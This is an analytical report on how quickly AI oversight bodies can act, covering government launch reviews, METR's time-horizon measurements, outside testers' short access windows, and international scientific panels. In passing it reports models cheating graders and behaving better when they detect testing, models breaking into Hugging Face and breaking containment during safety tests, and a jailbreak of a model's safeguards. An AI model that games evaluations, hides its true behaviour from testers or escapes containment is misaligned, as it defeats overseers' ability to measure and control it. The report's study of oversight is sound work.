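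Waiting for a release is also less disruptive than a recall. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their software for anything that used Fable 5, directly or indirectly, and to block or reroute those calls. Most of OpenAI's customers had nothing to disconnect because they had never had access to GPT-5.6.

OpenAI objected that this kind of restriction keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems. A short delay probably doesn't hurt defenders much. CyberScoop estimates that open models run six to eight months behind the leading companies, so defenders have roughly 180 to 240 days with a new closed model before attackers can download something similar. A 13-day delay would use up 5 to 7 per cent of that time. The 90-day review in the draft order could have used up 38 to 50 per cent, unless the government gave defenders early access.

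By the same arithmetic, holding GPT-5.6 back for 13 days has a limited benefit. The delay mainly prevents people from misusing GPT-5.6 during those days, and they would have to get past its safeguards to do so. It doesn't obviously postpone the arrival of an equivalent open model.

A longer wait might not have exposed Amazon's bypass either. The US government, the UK institute and private firms had helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, yet the government still learned of the bypass within three days of the launch. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently make a model immune to every jailbreak. The company complained that if one narrow bypass is enough to stop a release, no leading model could ever go on sale.

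The angriest criticism was about fairness. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the result "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, complains that it has no consistent rules. Without published criteria or an appeal, officials could favour one company over another. Altman also confirmed in July that OpenAI and the administration were discussing a government stake in the company. Even honest officials may find it hard to judge a launch impartially if their government owns part of the company releasing the model or of a competitor.

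Even on the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent and based on technical facts. Its disagreement with the administration was therefore more about the evidence and procedure than about whether the government should ever delay a launch.

Making launches wait for tests would probably also crowd out more of CAISI's slow analysis, because a company that can't sell its main product wants an answer that week, and so do senior officials. The treasury secretary, the national cyber director and Lutnick all took part in approving GPT-5.6.

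### Results the public couldn't read

On 9 June, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of those officials. CAISI would continue to test models and share its findings within government. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies contributed to Trump's AI agenda.

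In a letter of 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure models, and that open findings help other researchers build better tests.

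Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help an attacker, and developers could train their models on leaked test questions. But CAISI can still publish a score, a margin of error and a short description of what it tested, as it did for Kimi K3.

CAISI published that assessment on 23 July, before the order's 60 days had run out, so the pause was not complete. Officials may have relaxed the instruction, or it may never have covered Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan had specifically told CAISI to evaluate in public. Anyone could read CAISI's own account of Kimi K3, but the public learned its verdict on Fable 5's safeguards from a sentence in Anthropic's announcement, and a company has no reason to pass on the less flattering parts of a government test.

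An interruption of a few months may do little harm to people following a single launch, who can usually get results elsewhere, but it is worse for anyone studying trends. If CAISI publishes its results for Chinese models and withholds those for American ones, outsiders can't check its estimate of the gap between the two countries, which is probably the most useful long-term figure it produces.

### "Not years, it is months"

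On 22 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off, the heads of six cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that frontier models would exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months," and wanted company boards to treat this as a serious business risk.

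It is a good example of strategic warning because the agencies asked people to change how they prepare, without naming an attacker, target or date. They told organisations to cut unnecessary connections to the internet, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported systems, restrict access to critical ones and rehearse for a breach. They admitted that none of this was new. An organisation that followed the advice would be better off even if the agencies had the timing badly wrong.

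But the statement was too vague to score. The agencies didn't say what models would be able to do, how likely this was or how many months they meant. CyberScoop took them to mean that advanced hacking ability would be available to the general public within the year, which is more specific than anything they wrote. Israeli ministers in 1973 had similar trouble interpreting the word "low".

A signpost would have helped readers judge the warning. For example, the agencies could have written that they expected a freely downloadable model to complete a simulated attack on a small company network by the end of 2026. Readers could then have seen the Kimi K3 result 31 days later as strong support for the warning. CyberScoop observes that the agencies cited no secret sources, so they could probably have published their evidence too. The five countries' agreement may also partly reflect shared evidence,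 as with the allied services before the Iraq war.

The warning was also hard to reconcile with the administration's other decision that month, the order of 12 June. The agencies urged organisations to use AI to defend themselves because attackers were already using it, but the order had taken Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were using it for defence. The first of them didn't get it back until 26 June.

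### Long-range work behind the restrictions

The public reason for each restriction concerned a single model. Officials cited the risk that hostile actors would jailbreak Fable 5. A source told Axios that the government had intervened on GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability. A classified study may have supported these decisions, but neither explanation mentions one.

In the spring, CAISI estimated that a leading Chinese open model was about eight months behind the frontier. This suggests that a ban on foreign users can gain about that much time if Chinese developers keep up their pace. The ban may have gained no time for the abilities in Amazon's report, since Anthropic found that a Chinese model could already reproduce them. The Five Eyes statement supported preparing for capable attackers, but gave no reason to restrict one model rather than another.

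The officials deciding about Fable 5 mostly needed a way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic conceded that the industry had no agreed scale, and afterwards began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft's criteria are how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it.

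By Anthropic's description, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question because weaker models could do the same things. It might score high on effort, since it mostly involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Officials would still need a rule for combining the scores, and the companies whose models it would keep on sale should probably not write it.

Working out such a scale takes months of debate and testing, which nobody can do between a Friday afternoon phone call and an evening deadline. The classified tests that Trump ordered on 2 June won't supply one either. They are meant to identify which models are powerful enough to need special treatment, but a very powerful model can still have a trivial jailbreak.

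## METR and the shrinking time for independent testing

Unlike the US government, METR has no power over launches. Its influence comes mostly from one chart, which shows how quickly the time horizon of the best models has grown since 2019. Each point comes from testing one model, and the growth between points can be used to calculate how much is lost when a test is late.

### From timed tasks to a trend

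METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it first pays specialists in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the same tasks as the models. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.

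The model tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original version of the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. The number α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

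Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour, and β is such that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. The model then has a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task, 33 per cent at two hours and 20 per cent at four. Its chance reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of 15 minutes or less.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and models usually finish them several times faster than people do. It also doesn't show how much success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

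METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fits a straight trend line. The slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate each horizon, so the method doesn't build in the exponential growth.

The doubling time depends on which years and tasks METR includes. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228. METR (2026) then calculated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The figure since 2019 uses older estimates for the earliest models.

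### The November results

METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Publicly available models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The 3.6-month doubling time (about 110 days) falls between two of the January figures, so it doesn't show by itself whether progress sped up or slowed down during 2026.

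The November update says in its title that capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is that the old tasks had become too easy for the models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated by February, meaning that the best models could already do most of it. In May METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The last model on its chart that month was Claude Mythos Preview, and METR didn't update the chart until 20 November, 196 days later. At the new doubling time, the best models' horizon would have grown about three and a half times in between.

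METR was still testing new models in those months, so its main shortage was probably of long enough tasks. Long tasks are slow and expensive to prepare. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would use 3,200 hours of specialist work, even if everyone succeeded. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the November set are also estimates.

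Work without a checkable answer is harder still. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own staff score them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful, though they rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An expert has to read every answer on tasks like these, so extra computers hardly speed up the scoring.

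Models also cheat, for example by tricking the scoring program into recording a success. METR searches for this automatically, and several people then check the suspicious runs. In its February progress report, METR also said that models can typically detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. A hurried evaluator could therefore miss the cheating and overestimate a model's skill, and could also mistake its good behaviour during the test for evidence that it is less dangerous than it is.

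### The cost of a late result

If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/D) during a delay of d months. The table compares the November doubling time with the seven months METR originally reported for 2019 to 2025. The last column starts from the November figure of 27 hours.

| Delay | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Best horizon by then, at 3.6 months |
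|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times | 272 hours |

A result that is three months late is now about as outdated as one six months late was under the slower trend. An oversight body that still takes as long to run its tests has therefore, in effect, become slower.

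These figures assume that growth continues at the same rate, but it could speed up or slow down. In the autumn, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion as roughly a doubling in the rate of progress there, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times and no foreseeable bottleneck. If that carries over to future models, growth could become faster than in the table. But the baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, so the 3.6-month figure may already include some of the gain.

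Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues the opposite for real work. He compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's tasks, using the stricter 80 per cent success threshold. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR would not be very surprised by a gap, since it warns that its tasks are much tidier than most jobs. A constant gap would leave the growth factors unchanged, because a horizon that is always one thirty-third as long still doubles just as often. But Naam found that the gap was widening, so on real work a late result may matter less than the table suggests.

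The table is probably more reliable for hacking than for most office work, because an attacker can easily check whether an attack succeeded. Even for hacking, a horizon ten times as long doesn't make a model ten times as dangerous. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

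### Error bars measured in months

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The top of that range is 4.3 times the bottom, and at the November doubling time, the trend takes about seven and a half months to grow by that much.

The range for the next model, Opus 4.6, was wider. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, a span equal to 13 months of growth. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that there were few very long tasks and the model could do nearly all of them, so it was hard to tell how much further it could go.

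Publishing one model's time horizon a month earlier therefore avoids a 21 per cent error in an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. This weakens the case for rushing time-horizon tests, but has little bearing on whether to rush tests of a model's safeguards.

Cotra's forecast shows how much the noise matters. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but in March, after the Opus 4.6 result, called the software forecasts much too conservative. If the February figure of 12 hours had been right, nine months of growth at the November rate would have brought the best models to about 68 hours. METR found horizons of up to 27 hours, so the January forecast now looks quite good. The February figure may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder than old ones of the same length.

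The intervals exaggerate the uncertainty when someone compares two models on the same tasks. METR calculates them from how much the estimates might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but an unusually easy set would raise both models' estimates. For the same reason, the trend is more certain than the individual intervals suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had biased the doubling time by giving harder tasks to more skilled people.

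A good estimate of the trend can partly make up for slow publication, because officials can use it to update an old result. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, give or take 10 per cent, a year's growth is between eight and 13 times. But the estimate can also become outdated, as the UK institute's doubling time for cyber tasks did within about two months. And the UK and US testers could not have learned from any trend that Kimi K3 could complete a simulated attack on a company network.

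### Days instead of weeks

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that companies were giving them far less time with new models, in some cases days instead of weeks. The article, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, also reports that testers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage.

A cap on daily runs can matter as much as the number of days available for testing. METR needs about 1,000 runs for a time-horizon estimate. In theory they take one day, but broken tasks, restarts and checks for cheating stretch the process to at least one or two weeks. If a shared connection allowed only 100 runs a day, the runs would take ten days, with no time in that period to repeat any that failed.

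Anthropic gave METR access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days. METR (2026) called its work a preliminary evaluation in the summary it wrote for the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. METR used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

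Ten business days is about the minimum for METR's usual procedure, but one example can't show that testing periods are shrinking. That claim depends on what testers told Axios, and testers have an interest in getting more time. Developers could easily publish in their system cards how many days each outside tester had with each model, which would settle the question.

New tests are also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cyber test, built from serious software flaws that nobody had published. To do this responsibly, he would have to buy the flaws on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. At those prices, a test with 41 flaws, as many as ExploitBench has, would cost between $2 million and $4 million. Once developers had fixed the flaws,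 the test would also be less useful for measuring whether models can find unknown ones.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testers get short windows and limited access because companies cooperate voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". METR also depends on AI companies for its slower work, since it uses access and computing credit from them for research and engineering. A tester who complains publicly about a four-day window may therefore risk losing access for long studies as well as for testing before the next launch.

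### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, another outside testing organisation, thinks more days of testing before release would not be enough. He wrote in July that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He argues that a capable model with bad aims can do damage while its developer is still training it or testing it internally. An evaluation in the final two weeks before release would come too late to prevent that.

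He had a recent example from that month, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their safety. No customer had to use the models for this to happen. The UK institute's incident a few weeks later also happened during testing, although some of the models involved may already have been on sale.

The argument is strong for harm that a model causes by itself, but weaker for misuse. A criminal can't use a model that is still inside a laboratory unless someone steals it, so the release date still matters a great deal for hacking by outsiders, and even more when the developer publishes the weights.

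Testing during training would also make an oversight body's schedule more predictable. Launches come in bunches, on dates the companies choose. The body could instead agree to test each developer's strongest internal model once a month. If it followed four developers, it would run four tests a month, slightly fewer than the five or so releases evaluators face now, and staff could plan longer research around the known dates.

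Earlier testing has drawbacks. Developers keep changing a model after the early tests, so the version released in June would need its own test even if the March version had passed. The public would also not know that a test had taken place, so a company could more easily refuse one quietly. And a testing body that filled its calendar with four cooperative developers would have no time set aside for another model like Kimi K3. Chan thought that earlier testing would help, but that it is still hard to build a secure box around something much smarter than its builders.

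METR has begun to try assessments that aren't timed to model releases. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to assess the near-term risk of losing control of AI across the whole industry, and its autumn study of Anthropic examined how the company worked rather than one new product. METR had unusually good access for the study, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

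METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But readers have to trust METR on a lot, and METR admits that much of the omitted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Time-horizon results are much easier to check because METR publishes the data, which others, including Nguyen and Fithian, have reanalysed.

### Whether companies act on the findings

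A faster test helps only if somebody acts on the result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, looked for public evidence that anybody does. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and testing organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the companies' own published standards.

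Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86 per cent, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response from the company. Governments did little better, with some documented effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings and binding action for only one of those.

A company counted as responding to a warning only if it announced a particular change, such as a new safeguard, and said that the outside finding had prompted it. Anthropic's new classifier after Amazon's report on Fable 5 is the sort of response the researchers were looking for. The 86 per cent of warnings without such a response may include some that developers acted on quietly, perhaps to avoid advertising the weakness. The true rate of response is therefore probably higher than 14 per cent, but outsiders can't tell how much higher.

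The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal rules, like those in the food, drug and aviation industries, for access, companies' responses and checking that companies have fixed the problem. An oversight body could start checking fixes without new powers by retesting a released model three months after reporting a fault.

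## Scientific panels that added a faster channel

METR began by testing single models and has since added slower studies, such as its autumn study of Anthropic. Scientific panels have moved the other way. The International AI Safety Report started as a long annual document, and its writers later added shorter updates. The United Nations' panel on AI plans short briefs between its annual reports, and a European Union panel can send the regulator a formal alert about a particular model.

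### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), had over 100 expert contributors, who had full discretion over its content. Its advisory panel has one nominee from each of 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. A government can therefore choose an adviser but can't remove a finding it dislikes. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line.

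The first two editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The second has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a document of that size needs time for checking after the writers stop adding evidence. For the first edition, they stopped on 5 December 2024, nearly eight weeks before publication. In those weeks, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a much stronger model than any the report covered, and Bengio had to add a note about it. If the writers allowed a similar interval for the second edition, they stopped adding evidence in early December 2025.

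By October 2025 the writers had decided that one report a year was not enough. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, in Transformer, gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These models were new and of uncertain importance when the first edition came out, but nine months later millions of people used them every day.

The writers therefore introduced Key Updates. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) describes these as "shorter, focused reports on critical developments". The first, on 15 October, covered new capabilities and their risks. The second, on 25 November, covered how companies, governments and researchers were managing those risks, including through technical safeguards. The writers said they had kept the same standards and international backing. If so,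 they gained speed mainly by narrowing the scope of each document, which seems safer than reducing the checks on it.

The full report followed on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) lists the report's subjects as capabilities, emerging risks, risk management and safeguards, roughly what the two updates had covered between them. The updates probably served as early versions of much of the report, leaving the writers less to do in the last two months.

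But the two updates and the full report all came out within 16 weeks, which did little for readers between editions. In the next ten months, the writers do not appear to have issued another Key Update or announced a date for the third edition. On the previous year's schedule, an update would have been due in mid-October. Officials who relied on the series got nothing new from it about Claude Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 or the agents that attacked outside systems in July.

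### Three findings after six months

Some of the February findings stayed current much longer than others. *AI Safety* (2026), a blog post that reproduces several of them, states that AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A year earlier, the figure had been under ten minutes.

"Reliably" probably refers to METR's 80 per cent measure, because Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached more than five hours on the 50 per cent measure. By 8 May the best result on the 80 per cent measure was 3.1 hours, about six times the report's February figure of half an hour. By early August, six months after publication, anyone still planning around half an hour was badly out of date. Extending the report's own trend, in which task length tripled every year, would have raised the figure to only about 52 minutes by then.

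The second finding was that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They had done so in July 2025, more than six months before the report came out. By 21 July 2026, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) had reported the solution of a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Olympiad questions are hard, but the people who set them already know the answers. The gold-medal finding was still accurate, but it had become a poor guide to what the best models could do.

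The report also described AI performance as "jagged", with leading systems still failing at some tasks that look simple. This finding was vaguer and has held up better. In METR's November results, models that could do more than a day of skilled programming still produced no useful designs for new evaluations. Designing an evaluation isn't simple, so this supports the general point that ability is uneven more than the specific claim about simple-looking tasks.

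The report's explanations may also stay accurate longer than its scores. One explanation was that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power. That can remain true through several generations of models. It also matters for regulation, because EU law classifies models partly by how much computing power was used to train them.

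### Qualified alerts in the European Union

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The panel can also send the Office a qualified alert, a formal notice that a particular model may be dangerous.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue an alert if it has "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk, a legal category that carries extra duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also add a model for other reasons, such as its number of users. The panel could use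 the second ground for a model that falls below the threshold but has become unusually capable through later refinement.

Suspicion is a low standard, and sensibly so, because proof would usually require access that the panel doesn't have. The procedure appears in European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. Panel members can start preparing an alert whenever they like, without a request from the AI Office. They must give the developer's contact point, the facts and their reasons.
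2. A simple majority of the panel must approve it. With 60 members, that means 31 votes.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to deal with a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks begin only once it has the answer.
4. The Office then closes the alert or, after informing the board of member states, uses its powers to demand information, evaluate the model or request changes.

The last step is backed by powers the Commission has had since 2 August 2026 to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

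Two weeks is quick for a regulator, but it may still be too slow for some releases. If the panel had approved an alert about Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day the model launched, the AI Office could have taken until 30 July to decide what to do, three days after Moonshot planned to publish the weights. In practice, the panel would also have needed several days to write the alert and collect votes.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from August 2025, during the year before it gained its full powers. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so the experts were available for only the last two months of that period.

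There is no public sign that the panel had issued an alert by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, describes the panel's work so far but mentions no alerts. The panel could have sent one privately, since the regulation does not specifically list alerts among the documents its secretariat must publish.

The panel has instead worked through the AI Office's ordinary channels. On 9 October it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Its members then contributed questions asking OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had broken containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. They began this work at least ten weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

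An alert about those incidents would probably have added little, because everyone at the AI Office already knew about them. The Office had also begun using its powers without the panel. It made its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Alerts should be more useful when outside experts notice something the Office has missed. Several panel members might do so, including Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research.

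Writing an alert isn't an attractive job, however. The Commission pays panel members for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no such pay for alerts they start themselves. Most members work at universities. An expert worried about a new model would have to write the case in their spare time, then persuade 30 colleagues to vote for it. The panel can make voting easier by treating silence as consent, but a member still has to write the alert.

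The AI Office may also struggle to respond. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and an urgent alert would take some of them away from their current evaluations. By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and funding of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a much broader subject and no enforcement role. It assesses the opportunities, risks and effects of AI for all member states, and its main reports are meant to inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments.

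The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its main product so far, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing abilities. The next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. In the meantime, the panel plans to write thematic briefs on new or fast-moving issues.

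Diplomats had only five days to absorb a report on seven subjects, although the panel had already published a summary in all six official UN languages. The annual report is also timed to the meetings, so a major development in June may go unreported for almost a year unless the panel covers it in a brief.

Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel members' observation that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. This is a good argument for publishing uncertain findings early. Doing so is harder for a large panel than for a testing body, because the panel's members first have to agree on how uncertain the findings are.

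The three panels also overlap. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and sits on the EU panel. This probably helps them avoid duplicating work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier partly to complement the UN panel. But the same warning from all three would not be three independent opinions, because the panels share a leading member and read much of the same research.

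### Consensus against speed

The strongest reason to accept the delay is that many governments can't test a frontier model and may not trust those that can. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek may have been sound, but Howard Lutnick used it to declare that American AI was dominant. An official in Brazil or Indonesia could reasonably wonder whether the evaluation was partly an advertisement. The same conclusion is harder to dismiss as advertising when experts from dozens of countries reach it.

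A large panel can also compare evidence that individual testers collect for their own purposes. For example, METR's time horizons are much longer than those Naam calculated from company data, and the two lead to different expectations about real work. A testing body has no reason to reconcile them in launch week, but a panel preparing an annual report can examine why they differ and explain which figure suits which decision.

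The claim that governments agree is weaker. Nominating an adviser doesn't commit a country to the findings, and the Australian Government's *First key update* (2025) notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The lack of recommendations probably makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to support the series, but it also lets them accept the same evidence and still disagree about what to do. Uuk cites a Politico report that 22 countries, including Finland and Norway, wanted a new international monitoring body for AI safety. The EU supported the idea, while the United States opposed international regulation. More evidence might not settle that disagreement, because the United States objected that regulation would slow innovation.

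Critics are right that the capability figures in annual reports describe models people have already replaced. At METR's latest growth rate, the length of tasks that models can complete increases about tenfold between one edition and the next. The criticism applies less to risk management, where a weakness such as the lack of an agreed scale for jailbreaks can last for years. Yet the reports present both kinds of statement with the same authority. Writers could give the test date and the recent growth rate beside every capability figure, so that a reader six months later can make a rough correction.

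Key Updates cannot remove the delay completely, because their writers summarise other people's research. When METR went 196 days without updating its chart, a Key Update in September could not have supplied the missing results. To warn about a new model within days, a panel would need early access to test results, or members who were doing the tests.

In 2026, the panels' long reports also crowded out their faster work, which reverses the usual pattern. At the CIA, the daily brief was due every morning and the long study could wait. For the panels, governments had summits on fixed dates in India and Geneva, so the long reports came out in time for them. The next Key Update had no set date, and no rule requires the EU panel to consider each month whether any model warrants an alert. A monthly vote on that question would take the experts little time and give a worried member a regular occasion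 to raise a concern.

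## Ways to divide the work

An oversight body with a fixed staff must decide who does the long studies, which models to test thoroughly, and how much to publish before the evidence is complete. Organisations that deal with foreign countries, trains and medical devices have faced similar choices, and their experience gives some idea of each option's drawbacks.

### Separate teams or one unit per subject

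The Kerr Group's *A Holistic Vision for the Analytic Unit* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2006) proposed that a single unit handle everything about one country, including daily items, research and long-term estimates. The WMD Commission wanted nearly the opposite, a research unit kept free of daily requests. The Kerr paper suggested trying the single unit on one or two countries first, perhaps Iran and North Korea. People from the agencies that collect intelligence would sit with the analysts, and the unit's head would be senior enough to direct money and collection.

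Two teams that cover the same events can confuse readers by describing them differently. One single-issue centre described the violence in Iraq as terrorism, while the Iraq office described it as an insurgency. An AI body could cause similar confusion if its launch team reported that Kimi K3 was far behind the best models and its trends team reported that open models were catching up. Both statements could be true, but a minister who received them separately might think that one team was wrong.

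Kerr and colleagues knew that daily work tends to take over in a unit like this. Some managers had described their analysts to them as "action junkies" who could answer narrow questions but knew little of the context. They therefore wanted to make research compulsory, even when nobody would publish it, because analysts build expertise by doing it. They also wanted to drop routine items that analysts wrote when they had nothing to say. They argued that policymakers wouldn't take the lack of a report to mean that the unit had disbanded.

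They also wanted the unit's resources to be "unconstrained", which avoids the hardest part of the problem, deciding whether limited staff should assess a new launch or work on a longer study.

In 2003 Davis also favoured putting most strategic warning in the regular units, where analysts would have expert colleagues and contacts with policymakers. He admitted that current work might crowd out strategic warning there, and proposed that leaders tell managers to prevent this. Given the CIA's record, an instruction alone probably wouldn't be enough. He still wanted to keep some specialised offices as a temporary base for analysts whose warnings contradicted their colleagues' views.

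In July 2025, the independent experts who had led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for AI developers, published a statement about the EU's AI Office. They wrote that its staff constantly had to meet urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the Office. They asked for a separate foresight unit, staffed by people with strong technical track records.

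For a body of a few dozen people, subject units seem better than separate offices, because the people who test models and the people who study trends need the same tasks and data. But the head of each unit would have to name people to be off launch duty for months at a time, since a rule that everyone must do research doesn't give anyone the hours for it.

### Sixty evaluators and twenty releases

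Suppose an oversight body has 60 evaluators who each work 20 days a month, so it has 1,200 person-days a month. A full assessment of one model takes 60 person-days, and a quick screening takes five.

| Plan for one month | Person-days | Share of staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten releases, all fully assessed | 600 | 50% |
| Twenty releases, all fully assessed | 1,200 | 100% |
| Twenty releases screened, four fully assessed | 340 | 28% |
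| Twenty releases screened, eight fully assessed | 580 | 48% |

When releases rise from ten to twenty, fully assessing every model takes all the available time. Triage, sorting cases quickly so that the serious ones get most of the attention, reduces this to 28 per cent.

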